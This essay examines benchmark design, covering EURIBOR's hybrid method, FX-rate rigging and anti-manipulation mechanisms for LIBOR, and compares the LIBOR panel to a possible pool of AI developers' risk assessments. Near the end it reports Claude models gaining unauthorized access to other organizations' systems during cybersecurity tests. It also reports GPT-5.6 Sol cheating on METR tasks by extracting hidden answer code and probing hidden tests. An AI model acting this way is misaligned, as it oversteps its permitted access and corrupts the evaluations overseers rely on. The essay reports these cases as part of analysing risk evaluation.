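The euro area kept EURIBOR, a benchmark that includes bank credit risk. Its administrator, the European Money Markets Institute (EMMI), first tried to base it entirely on trades. EMMI's *Reforms* describes a trial from September 2016 to February 2017 with data from 31 banks in 12 countries. For most loan lengths, the rate would have depended on a few trades by a few banks, which EMMI decided was not robust enough.

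EURIBOR adopted a hybrid method in 2019, with three levels much like LIBOR's, and dropped the question about a hypothetical prime bank. It now measures the rate at which banks in a group of European countries could borrow large sums without collateral from other banks or other lenders. But the hybrid method left a lot of room for judgement. ING's *Rates* reports that in January 2024 about 44% of contributions to the six-month and twelve-month rates came from the third level, where banks used their own models and estimates.

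EMMI abolished that level between May and October 2024. If a bank has no suitable recent trades, a formula now updates its last contribution, as EMMI's *Consultation Paper on Enhancements to EURIBOR's Hybrid Methodology* (2023) sets out:

$$\text{new contribution} = \text{last contribution} + \text{change in } F + \text{change in } (E - F)$$

$F$ is a nearly risk-free rate that EMMI derives from the swap market for the same loan length, and $E$ is EURIBOR itself. The last term represents changes in lenders' views of how risky banks are. It has to use EURIBOR figures that are already public, since the new one doesn't exist yet. For example, if a bank last contributed 2.40%, and since then $F$ has risen from 2.20% to 2.23% and the gap between EURIBOR and $F$ has widened from 0.15 to 0.16 percentage points, the bank's new contribution is 2.44%.

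No one at the bank chooses this figure, so neither a worried manager nor a trader can ask for a different one. But the adjustment for risk is the same for every bank on the panel. If one bank gets into trouble and lenders stop dealing with it, its contribution will keep moving with everyone else's until it borrows again. The formula therefore prevents a weak bank from hiding its condition by lying, but doesn't measure that condition. EURIBOR's past movements also help to set contributions for banks without trades, so the benchmark feeds back into itself. To limit the damage from a single unusual trade, EMMI proposed that a contribution could serve as a starting point only if it was in line with the bank's usual pattern or came from a large enough volume of borrowing.

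EMMI removed judgement even though it said banks' models had followed their funding costs adequately. It said the controls around those models were expensive and put banks off joining. Banks had been leaving for years, and the panel had shrunk from a high of 44 to 26 by June 2014. The simpler method seems to have helped. EMMI (2024) counted 19 banks when the change was complete and expected two more within weeks. In *Upcoming changes to the Euribor Panel*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) judged that Barclays' departure on 27 February 2026 posed no threat to the rate. Belgium's KBC joined the same year, and EMMI's *Euribor Panel Banks' Adherence to the Code of Obligations of Panel Banks* (2026) lists 21 members as of 3 June.

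The Euribor calculation still discards the highest and lowest 15% of contributions, according to euribor.eu's *Euribor Data Source*. Since 29 June 2026, banks' contributions have had three decimal places instead of two, one of several small changes that EMMI (2026) announced after its yearly review. EMMI also publishes monthly figures on how often banks used each level and how much borrowing lay behind the rate, according to its *Transparency* page. The figures don't name any bank, so readers can judge how solid the benchmark is without learning which bank looks weak.

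EMMI, the body in charge of Euribor, is not so different from the BBA, since national banking associations founded it. But a public authority now supervises it. The Brussels Times' *Euribor benchmark expands with KBC Bank, but scrutiny over reliability grows* explains that ESMA supervises EMMI while national regulators supervise the banks.

### Rigging real trades

A benchmark based on real trades can still be manipulated through those trades. The best-known case concerns the WM/Reuters rates for foreign currencies, which came largely from trades in the minute around 4 p.m. in London. Many investors asked their bank to exchange money at the 4 p.m. rate, whatever it was. Duffie and Stein explain how a dealer could exploit this by trading for itself a few seconds earlier. Suppose clients have ordered €500 million at the 4 p.m. rate. The dealer buys the euros beforehand at an average of $1.3495,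 and its buying helps push the benchmark up to $1.3510. It then sells to its clients at that price and makes $750,000.

In November 2014, the FCA fined five banks about £1.1 billion for failing to control this business. Traders at different banks had shared information about their clients' orders in chat rooms and worked together to try to move the benchmark. The failings continued until October 2013, more than a year after Barclays' LIBOR fine. The administrator later widened the benchmark's calculation window from one minute to five, which makes the rate more expensive to manipulate.

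EURIBOR is more exposed to manipulation than SOFR because its underlying market is thin. In 2021 EMMI halved the minimum size of an eligible trade to €10 million so that more trades would count. Duffie and Stein warn that small trades are the easiest to distort and recommend giving them less weight. Suppose a bank's only three-month loan of the day is for €10 million, and it deliberately pays five basis points too much. This costs it €1,250. If its contribution is one of fifteen that count, EURIBOR could rise by a third of a basis point, which is worth €125,000 on €15 billion of swaps. The bank would need a lender, and its records would show the loan's date and counterparty, giving an investigator much better evidence than a submitter's private opinion. But the gain is large enough to tempt someone, and Duffie and Stein conclude that some manipulation may be unavoidable wherever a very large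 derivatives market depends on a much smaller one.

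## Could the rules have made honest reporting pay?

Better rules could probably have made LIBOR much less profitable to manipulate, but economists found none that would have stopped manipulation completely. A benchmark's administrator can't see the true rate, and the banks that know most about it may profit from distorting the benchmark. From 2012 onwards, economists proposed holding banks to the rates they state, fining them when their trades look wrong, or giving less weight to trades that are cheap to distort.

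*A Mechanism for LIBOR* (Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman, 2017) explains why honest reporting is harder to encourage in LIBOR than in most similar settings. Economists know how to design payments that make honesty each participant's best choice when each has one secret, such as how much a bidder values a painting. A LIBOR bank had two secrets, its borrowing cost and its exposure to the benchmark. An administrator who received a high figure could not tell whether the bank's costs were high or its traders would gain from a high rate, and the standard methods fail in that case.

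### Quotes that bind the bank

One simple idea was to let a bank's stated rate restrict what it could do for the rest of the day. Evans and Abrantes-Metz (2012) proposed this to Martin Wheatley's review in *Replacing the LIBOR with a Transparent and Reliable Index of Interbank Borrowing*. Abrantes-Metz was also working for investors who were suing the panel banks or considering it. Each morning, every bank would submit the highest rate it would pay to borrow from another panel bank and the lowest rate it would accept to lend to one. The benchmark would be the midpoint between the panel's highest borrowing rate and its lowest lending rate.

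All large banks would tell a clearing house about their loans to one another, and the clearing house would compare those loans with the banks' quotes. A bank that traded outside its own quoted range would pay a penalty unless it had a good explanation, such as a sudden, unforeseeable need for cash. Suppose a bank's true borrowing cost is 4.30%, but to look healthy it says it would pay no more than 4.10%. It must then either borrow at 4.30% and pay the penalty or go without borrowing that day.

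Evans and Abrantes-Metz preferred quotes to a benchmark based only on trades because quotes would still exist in a crisis. When few banks are borrowing, one large bank can move the average of trades just by entering or leaving the market, and on the worst days there may be no trades to average.

The commitment is also weakest on those days. A bank that can't find a three-month lender at any price loses nothing by promising not to pay more than 4.10%. Even in a normal market, the penalties would miss some false quotes, because they applied to trades outside a bank's range, not to refusals to trade inside it. If the best borrowing quote is 4.28% and the best lending quote is 4.32%, the benchmark is 4.30%. A bank whose traders want a higher rate could say it would pay up to 4.32%, which would raise the benchmark to 4.32%, and then borrow at 4.28% as usual. Evans and Abrantes-Metz accepted that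 the formula needed more work to prevent cheating.

The obvious fix is to let other banks insist on trading at the rate a bank quotes. Coulter and colleagues mention in a short summary of their paper that Australia and Israel had similar arrangements, under which banks might have to lend at the rates they stated.

### Asking the lenders

Coulter and colleagues kept binding quotes out of the benchmark and used them to check it. Each day would go as follows:

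1. The administrator announces how it will calculate fines.
2. The banks borrow as they choose, and the administrator sets LIBOR as the plain average of the rates on their loans.
3. With LIBOR already set, the administrator asks each panel bank for the lowest rate at which it would lend a fixed sum to each of the others.
4. The administrator uses these answers and the day's loans to work out a comparison rate for each bank, and fines the bank according to how far its own loans were from that rate.

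To get honest answers at the third step, the administrator draws a rate at random for each borrower. If any banks have said they would lend to that borrower at the drawn rate or less, the administrator picks one of them at random, and that bank has to lend at the drawn rate. The money goes to the administrator, who repays it only if the borrower would have repaid a similar loan.

Suppose Bank B would profit from lending to Bank A at any rate above 4.30%. If Bank B says 4.35% and the administrator draws 4.32%, it misses a profitable loan. If it says 4.25% and the administrator draws 4.27%, it may have to make a loan that loses money. Its answer affects whether it lends but not the rate it receives, so its best answer is 4.30%. It also has no reason to lie to benefit its derivatives, because LIBOR can no longer change that day.

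The comparison rate for bank $i$ contains none of the bank's own figures:

$$\hat{Y}_i = \alpha \times (\text{average rate on other banks' loans}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{average lending rate stated by other banks})$$

The administrator chooses the weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1. Loans are plentiful, but other banks may have distorted them. Banks state their lending rates honestly, but each rate is a slightly noisy guide to the market. Coulter and colleagues show that the stated rates should always have some weight in the comparison rate, and that in some conditions the administrator should use only the stated rates. It should also set the fine as high as the law allows.

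### An example with three banks

In an invented example, three banks each take out one loan, and each could borrow at 4.30%. Bank A gains $30,000 for every basis point that LIBOR rises, while Banks B and C have no exposure. When the administrator asks about lending, B answers 4.31% for A and 4.29% for C, and C answers 4.30% for both of the others. These four rates average 4.30%, and B and C also borrowed at 4.30%, so A's comparison rate is 4.30% whatever the value of $\alpha$.

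A can push LIBOR up by deliberately borrowing at too high a rate. Each extra basis point raises the average of the three loans by a third of a basis point, which is worth $10,000 to A. Coulter and colleagues assume that the cost of trading at a bad price and the fine both grow with the square of the distortion. Suppose that overpaying by $x$ basis points costs A $1,000 × $x^2$, and that the fine is $4,000 × $x^2$. A then does best by overpaying by 5 basis points if there are no fines, and by 1 basis point if there are.

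| | No fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on A's loan | 4.35% | 4.31% |
| LIBOR (honest value 4.30%) | 4.317% | 4.303% |
| A's gain on its derivatives | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of overpaying | $25,000 | $1,000 |
| Fine | none | $4,000 |
| A's profit from manipulation | $25,000 | $5,000 |

The fines remove four-fifths of the error, but A still manipulates its report. The fine starts from zero, so a small move away from 4.30% costs almost nothing, and a bank with any exposure will make one.

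With $n$ banks making $T$ loans each, the error that manipulation adds to LIBOR is

$$\frac{\bar{R}}{nT(\delta + a)}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the banks' average exposure, $\delta$ measures how expensive it is to trade at a bad price, and $a$ measures the size of the fine. In the example, $\bar{R}$ is $10,000, $\delta$ is 2,000 and $a$ is 8,000, which gives a third of a basis point.

Coulter and colleagues prove that LIBOR would then be an unbiased estimate of the true rate, meaning that its errors would average out to zero over many days, though it could still be wrong on any given day. The errors would average out even without fines, because the model's banks are as likely to want a high rate as a low one. The fines make the daily errors smaller.

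Larger panels also do better under the formula. Sixty loans from twenty banks give the same $nT$ as sixty loans from ten, but manipulation adds half as much variance because the exposures of twenty banks cancel out better.

If there were no loans, banks would go back to estimating their borrowing costs, and the administrator would fine them using only the stated lending rates. That would still have improved on the actual LIBOR, because a bank that reported too low a rate would have been contradicting competitors who had to back their answers with money.

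### What the mechanism can't handle

The administrator needs to know the banks' average exposure, though not any individual bank's. If all three banks in the example always gained $30,000 for each basis point that LIBOR rose, LIBOR would be one basis point too high every day, even with the fines. The administrator could subtract that extra basis point only if it knew the average exposure.

Coulter and colleagues left out the signalling motive, reasoning that the three-month delay in publishing submissions had weakened it. Their result therefore has little bearing on the lowballing of 2008.

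Coulter and colleagues also assume that every bank faces the same underlying rate. An honest bank that paid 20 basis points more than the others because lenders distrusted it would look like a manipulator and be fined for telling the truth. The mechanism can allow for such a difference if it is constant and the administrator can observe it, but in autumn 2008 these differences were changing quickly. It might help to compare each bank's report only with the rates at which other banks said they would lend to it. The fines would also have to be enforceable, and Coulter and colleagues cap them because a financial stability regulator might forbid a fine large enough to threaten a bank.

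Collusion is the most serious difficulty, given what happened at the LIBOR banks. If banks dealt with each other on only one day, an agreement to lie about lending rates would fail, since each bank would risk a bad loan for no benefit. Two banks with similar exposures could still lend to each other at the same false rate and cancel out their losses, though both would risk fines. But banks deal with each other every day, and a bank that expects future favours has a reason to keep a dishonest promise. Traders at Barclays and other panel banks exchanged favours for years. Coulter and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism can discourage collusion but not eliminate it.

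### Weighting trades by size

An administrator that cannot fine anyone can still decide how much each trade counts. In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) look for the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the benchmark and the true value when some traders may be distorting their prices.

The administrator has to balance reducing noise against preventing manipulation. Even honest trades differ from the true value because of bargaining or timing, and averaging many trades cancels much of this noise. Equal weights cancel the most if all trades are equally noisy, but they also make manipulation cheap. If a $1 million loan counted as much as a $200 million one, a manipulator would always choose to overpay on the small loan because it costs less. Oil traders reportedly used this tactic, selling a small amount at a loss to lower the published price and then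 buying shiploads at that price.

Duffie and Dworczak find that a benchmark should give very small trades almost no weight. The weight should rise with the size of the trade, but more and more slowly, and in many cases it should eventually stop rising. A trader who makes an enormous trade may be doing so because he has an enormous position in derivatives, so his price shouldn't dominate the benchmark. In their examples, a weight that rises linearly up to a threshold and then stays constant is close to ideal.

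The following table applies three sets of weights to four invented loans, with a threshold of $50 million for the last column:

| Size of loan | Equal weights | Weights proportional to size | Proportional up to $50 million, then constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 25% | under 1% | 1% |
| $10 million | 25% | 4% | 9% |
| $50 million | 25% | 19% | 45% |
| $200 million | 25% | 77% | 45% |

The threshold works only if the administrator can tell when several trades are really one. If the borrower of $200 million splits its loan into four loans of $50 million, each gets the full weight. When the administrator can't detect or prevent this, it does best to weight trades in proportion to their size, because splitting then gains nothing. The result is the volume-weighted average price, which exchanges already used to settle many futures contracts. Duffie and Dworczak assumed at first that traders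 did not collude. In the version published in 2021, they also identified the only weighting of this kind that withstands a certain form of collusion.

Even the best weights don't eliminate manipulation when a large derivatives market depends on a thinly traded one. Duffie and Dworczak show that even if an administrator could find weights that made every trader honest, it might do better to tolerate some manipulation, because those weights could make the benchmark noisier.

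They considered only weights that depend on the size of a trade, so they could not compare an average with a median. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, finds that which is safer depends on how the cost of manipulation varies with the size of the distortion. Suppose there are five prices of 4.30% and a manipulator wants to raise the benchmark by one basis point. If the cost of distorting a price grows with the square of the distortion, the cheapest way to move the mean is to raise all five prices by one basis point, for a total cost of 5. Moving the median requires raising only three, for a cost of 3, so the mean is safer. But if distorting a price costs the same however large the distortion, the manipulator can move the mean by raising one price by five basis points, for a cost of 1. Moving the median still requires raising three prices, so the median is safer. When both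 kinds of cost matter, the best choice is generally a trimmed mean.

A trader who wanted to move LIBOR had to persuade a submitter at each bank. Asking for two basis points was probably not much harder than asking for one, which favours a median. But very large lies would have attracted attention, so a trimmed mean was a defensible choice.

### What would have helped in 2008

Bonaldi used his model of banks' submissions to estimate how much less the banks would have misreported under different incentives. He ran it once with misreporting ten times as costly and once with no signalling motive, but did not simulate any of the proposals above. In his baseline simulation of the months after Lehman Brothers failed, LIBOR differed from the honest rate by about 21 basis points on average. The gap fell to 2 basis points when misreporting was more costly, and to 1 without the signalling motive.

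The first result follows almost directly from the model's setup. The cost of a false submission grows with the square of the lie's size, so multiplying that cost by ten cuts the most profitable lie to roughly a tenth of its size. The simulation doesn't show what fines or inspections would make misreporting ten times as costly.

The second result suggests that hiding banks' submissions could have done more good in the crisis than any change to the averaging formula. But Bonaldi warns that supervisors could bring back the signalling motive if they used submissions to judge which banks were in trouble. In the calmer conditions of 2010, removing that motive still left the simulated LIBOR about 1 basis point too high, because banks' exposures gave them another reason to misreport. Making misreporting more costly left virtually no distortion.

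### Why LIBOR did not adopt these designs

Coulter and colleagues assumed that LIBOR would survive, as official reviews had recommended. Their paper appeared in October 2017, three months after Andrew Bailey had set LIBOR on course to end because there were too few trades, and no system of weights or fines could create more trades. The mechanism could have run on stated lending rates alone, but then LIBOR would again have been an average of banks' estimates, which regulators were trying to stop relying on.

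Banks that already wanted to leave the LIBOR panel would also have had to agree to take part. Coulter and colleagues' mechanism and the committed quotes would both have exposed them to penalties, and the mechanism could have required them to lend. Coulter and colleagues hoped that a more accurate benchmark would attract banks back. Evans and Abrantes-Metz thought the government might have to force large banks to participate, perhaps for five years or permanently.

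## How closely would a pool of AI developers' risk assessments resemble the LIBOR panel?

A pool of AI developers' risk assessments would share LIBOR's central weakness. Competing companies would report judgements about themselves, each with a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders could rarely prove an answer wrong. The pool would also lack the market prices that LIBOR's critics could compare with the banks' submissions. However, some developers may have reasons to overstate their risks, whereas no bank in the financial crisis wanted to look weaker than it was.

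The analogy is largely untested. The nearest published comparison may be in a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It cites critics who say that letting AI companies write their own rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Their comparison is with self-regulation in banking generally, not with LIBOR.

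### Why pool risk assessments?

The case for pooling starts from a problem that arises even when every developer is honest and means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse, which can arise when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. Each member acts if it thinks the action would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone and the group acts too often.

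Suppose five developers could each release the same powerful AI system. The true value of releasing it is −1, on a scale where anything below zero means more harm than good. The developers don't know this, and their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.8 and +0.2. The average is exactly right, but the fifth developer releases the system because its own estimate is above zero, even though the other four hold back.

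In the model, each estimate is the true value $V^*$ plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is smaller than $x$, the chance that at least one of $N$ developers wrongly favours a harmful release is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N$$

The table assumes a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows how often the developers would make the wrong decision if they all followed the average of their estimates.

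| Developers | At least one wrongly favours release | The average wrongly favours release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% |

Pooling looks very attractive on these assumptions. Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy is for members to share their data and reasoning, although they warn that this can be expensive, that the information itself may be dangerous, and that people may still disagree afterwards. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also suggested that a dissenter could keep its own opinion but follow the group's decision, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

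A developer could also correct for the curse on its own. If it is about to release something that everyone else has held back, its estimate of the release's value is probably the highest, and so probably too high. In one of the paper's examples, where an action is as likely to be good as bad, each of two members should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, rather than zero. With four members, the threshold rises to 1. A blog post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues on similar grounds that the curse is not a flaw in collective action as such. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

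The LIBOR record raises a different objection to the model, which assumes that nobody acts out of self-interest and that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If all five developers overrate the benefits of release by 0.5, the average wrongly favours release 13% of the time instead of 1.3%. If they all overrate them by 1, it is wrong half the time. Honest developers can have a similar problem when they rely on the same evidence. If half the variance of each developer's error comes from a source all five share, the average is wrong about 10% of the time.

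### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes a system card with each new model. It also publishes Risk Reports covering all its models, which appear every three to six months according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One risk it rates is that a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems could act against its developers' intentions in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

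On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated this risk "very low". Six days later, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its August Risk Report raised the rating to "low", and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the new rating on 1 September. Anthropic explained that the incidents had made it less certain. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Anthropic apparently considered both ratings defensible and chose the higher one.

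OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses capability levels that describe what a model could do. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had decided that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

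OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level, but OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. "Critical" therefore describes the model's abilities, while Anthropic's "low" describes how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, so averaging the two ratings would make no sense.

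No organization appears to combine developers' judgements into one figure, though several plans would bring them closer together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the plan to a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled his proposal on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

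In November 2026, seven companies including OpenAI and Anthropic backed a French government appeal for independent assessments. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. The directory would resemble the BBA's daily list of submissions more than LIBOR itself.

### Where the two cases are alike

LIBOR submitters often had to estimate the interest rate on a loan that nobody had offered them. AI developers also have to answer hypothetical questions. For one of its risk thresholds, Anthropic has to judge whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, but it can test only parts of this. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a set of virology questions on which experts averaged 0.22, but Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full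 confidence" whether a model crosses the threshold, so it treated Opus 5 as having crossed it as a precaution.

A higher threshold concerns weapons that don't yet exist. On automated tests related to this threshold, Opus 5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable, partly because of three trial runs in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to a particular target. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one run. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one of its two runs and none in the other. Anthropic may well be right, but another honest assessor could have given more weight to the tests and less to the three runs.

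One kind of evidence for these judgements is also getting weaker. In its August report on an unreleased model, Model 2, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). LIBOR submitters had a similar problem in 2007, when banks largely stopped lending to each other.

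A risk rating can be poorly supported without being false. In May 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support this claim.

Developers publish these ratings under their own names and compete for customers and investors. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that competition encourages them to improve their models at the expense of safety, and that so much of the work is secret that outsiders find safety claims difficult or impossible to check. A high rating can also restrict what a developer does next. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. A bank that submitted a high LIBOR rate might lose lenders' confidence, but the submission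 did not require it to hold back a product. In this respect, a developer may have a stronger reason to report a low figure than a bank did.

Barclays' managers watched the other banks' submissions and tried to keep their own from standing out. Some AI developers also consider their competitors, but openly and for a different purpose. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker precautions. The reasoning is that one more such model would add little to the danger.

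A pool's average could be badly misleading if each developer reports only the risk that its own model adds. Suppose five developers release equally dangerous models. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, because people who wanted to do harm could use one of the other four. The average of the five reports would then be low, even if the danger from all five models together was large.

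A pool would probably have few members. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That is fewer than the seven banks on the Australian dollar LIBOR panel, whose rate a few false submissions could easily distort.

The members' errors would also be correlated, because developers test in similar ways. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that developers still do much of their testing themselves, but Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* finds that the main American companies' safety frameworks share a structure, though they differ in rigour.

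Developers also share some tests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI use ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Both companies have also turned to METR for outside evaluation, according to Anthropic's September system card and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a shared test or evaluator misses a danger, several developers could underrate it at once. Averaging their assessments would not correct the error, just as averaging would not have corrected LIBOR submissions if every panel member had believed the same broker's skewed prediction.

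### Where they differ

The banks on the LIBOR panel all answered the same question, but AI developers define their own risk categories and thresholds. Some of their disagreement is about substance rather than wording. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) examines each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and attributes some of the unsolved problems to a lack of scientific or technical consensus.

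Even with a common definition, it would matter whose model each developer assesses. In the formal model of the unilateralist's curse, everyone estimates the value of the same action, which is assumed to be equally good or bad whoever takes it. This is closer to EURIBOR, whose banks all estimated the rate for a hypothetical prime bank. Developers' current self-assessments are more like LIBOR, because each developer reports on its own models. Averaging Anthropic's rating of Claude with OpenAI's rating of Astra would not correct a mistake about either model.

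To avoid the curse, developers would have to assess the same proposed release, which would usually be a competitor's. They would know less about the model than the company that built it, and they would benefit if its release were delayed. A pool designed this way could therefore lead developers to exaggerate their competitors' risks instead of understating their own.

LIBOR banks also reported far more often. A panel bank submitted a rate for each currency and loan length about 250 times a year, which gave economists plenty of data to search for suspicious patterns. A developer that reported four times a year would take more than 60 years to produce as many reports as a bank submitted in one year for a single rate. The slower pace would also make copying easier. A Barclays submitter could see what other banks had reported the day before, but a developer would have months to study its competitors'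 reports before writing its own next report.

Economists could roughly check LIBOR against market prices such as the cost of insuring a bank's debt, but no comparable price exists for the risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

Outcomes would also be a poor check on the estimates. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% if the first is right and 95% if the second is right, so five quiet years would tell us very little about which estimate was better. If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would come too late to be of use.

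Smaller incidents provide earlier evidence, but even these can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests before its disclosure in July 2026 and found three cases of unauthorized access. The search missed some records, and Anthropic didn't find a fourth case, from January, until August. By contrast, a Barclays submitter could sometimes compare the rate he was submitting with the rate he was paying that same day.

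Developers may also want to overstate some risks. A company might hope to earn a reputation for candour, or to support rules that its competitors would find harder to meet. A "Critical" rating is a warning, but customers can also read it as a sign that Astra is unusually good at finding software flaws. These incentives don't show that any developer has exaggerated, but they do mean that a high rating isn't necessarily honest, even though it looks like an admission against the company's interest.

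The evidence so far doesn't fit simple lowballing. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating even though it thought it could probably have defended the lower one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information, assuming it has not left out the worst. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* compares corporate research on AI safety with the tobacco industry's interference in medical research, but accepts that the analogy has limits because some leading figures in AI themselves draw attention to the risks.

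Mixed motives would make a pooled figure harder to interpret. Lenders could correct for an understatement shared by all the LIBOR banks if they knew its size. To correct an average of developers' ratings, a reader would need to know which companies had understated their risks, which had overstated them, and by how much.

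## What would the LIBOR experience change in the design of such a pool?

The designers of a pool of AI risk assessments could avoid some of LIBOR's failures by keeping unusual reports, tying every report to evidence that outsiders can check, and appointing supervisors whom the developers do not choose. However, an unusual report may be mistaken or deliberately misleading, tests that outsiders can check leave out much of what matters, and developers may be less open with a supervisor they did not choose.

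### One warning among five reports

Suppose five developers each estimate the probability that a particular AI system will cause a catastrophe within a year of its release. They all use the same definition of a catastrophe, although developers today do not share one. Their reports are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 20%.

The plain average is 5.6%. If the pool discards the highest and lowest reports, as LIBOR's trimming did, the average of the other three is 2.33%. The highest report was the only warning, and trimming removes it. Suppose the four developers with the lower figures all halve them, perhaps because they want to look safe or because they rely on the same flawed test. The trimmed mean also halves, to 1.17%.

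| Reports (%) | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 | 5.6% | 2.33% | 2% |
| 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 20 | 4.8% | 1.17% | 1% |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.2% | 2.33% | 2% |
| 1, 2, 2, 3, 80 | 17.6% | 2.33% | 2% |

A reader who saw only a trimmed mean of 2.33% could not tell whether the fifth developer had reported 3%, 20% or 80%.

LIBOR could afford to lose this kind of information more easily. If one bank really had to pay a percentage point more than the rest, that was mostly a fact about the bank, and most users of the benchmark wanted to know about the market. A developer that reports 20% may have learned something about the system that the others have missed. Even a sceptic should give that possibility some weight. If there is a one in four chance that the right figure is 20%, and otherwise it is 2%, the overall probability is

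$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 6.5\%$$

which is almost three times the trimmed mean.

But the fifth developer may be wrong, or it may want to delay a competitor. Suppose the pool delays any release for which the plain average reaches 5%. The other four reports add up to 8%, so the fifth developer can force a delay by reporting 17%. Trimming prevents this, which is the best argument for it. But no averaging formula can ignore a dishonest report of 20% and still count an honest one, because the two numbers are the same.

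The pool could instead publish all five figures and treat the gap between them as a reason to investigate. The administrator would ask the fifth developer for its evidence, then ask the other four whether they had looked for the same problem. If the evidence held up, the others could revise their estimates; if not, the administrator could publish its reasons for doubting the high figure. A developer that had invented the 20% would have to defend it to people who understood the subject.

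One assessment already reports disagreement instead of averaging it away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before. Most of the METR staff involved settled on about twice as fast for well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous and that METR said a rate of 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised it.

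If the administrator investigates only outliers, a developer that believes the risk is 20% has a reason to report 3%, much as Barclays' managers lowered submissions to avoid standing out. The administrator should therefore also pick some ordinary reports at random and examine them just as closely. Random checks would help with the shared understatement too, because the four developers who halved their figures don't stand out from one another.

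### What could take the place of trades?

After LIBOR was reformed, banks had to base their submissions on real borrowing wherever they could. A pool of developers could similarly ask for test results, incident records and outside replication. This evidence would make it harder for developers to submit judgements that suit them, though none of it is as simple as the interest rate on a loan.

Tests most resemble trades because they produce numbers. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. The set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

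GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
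| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
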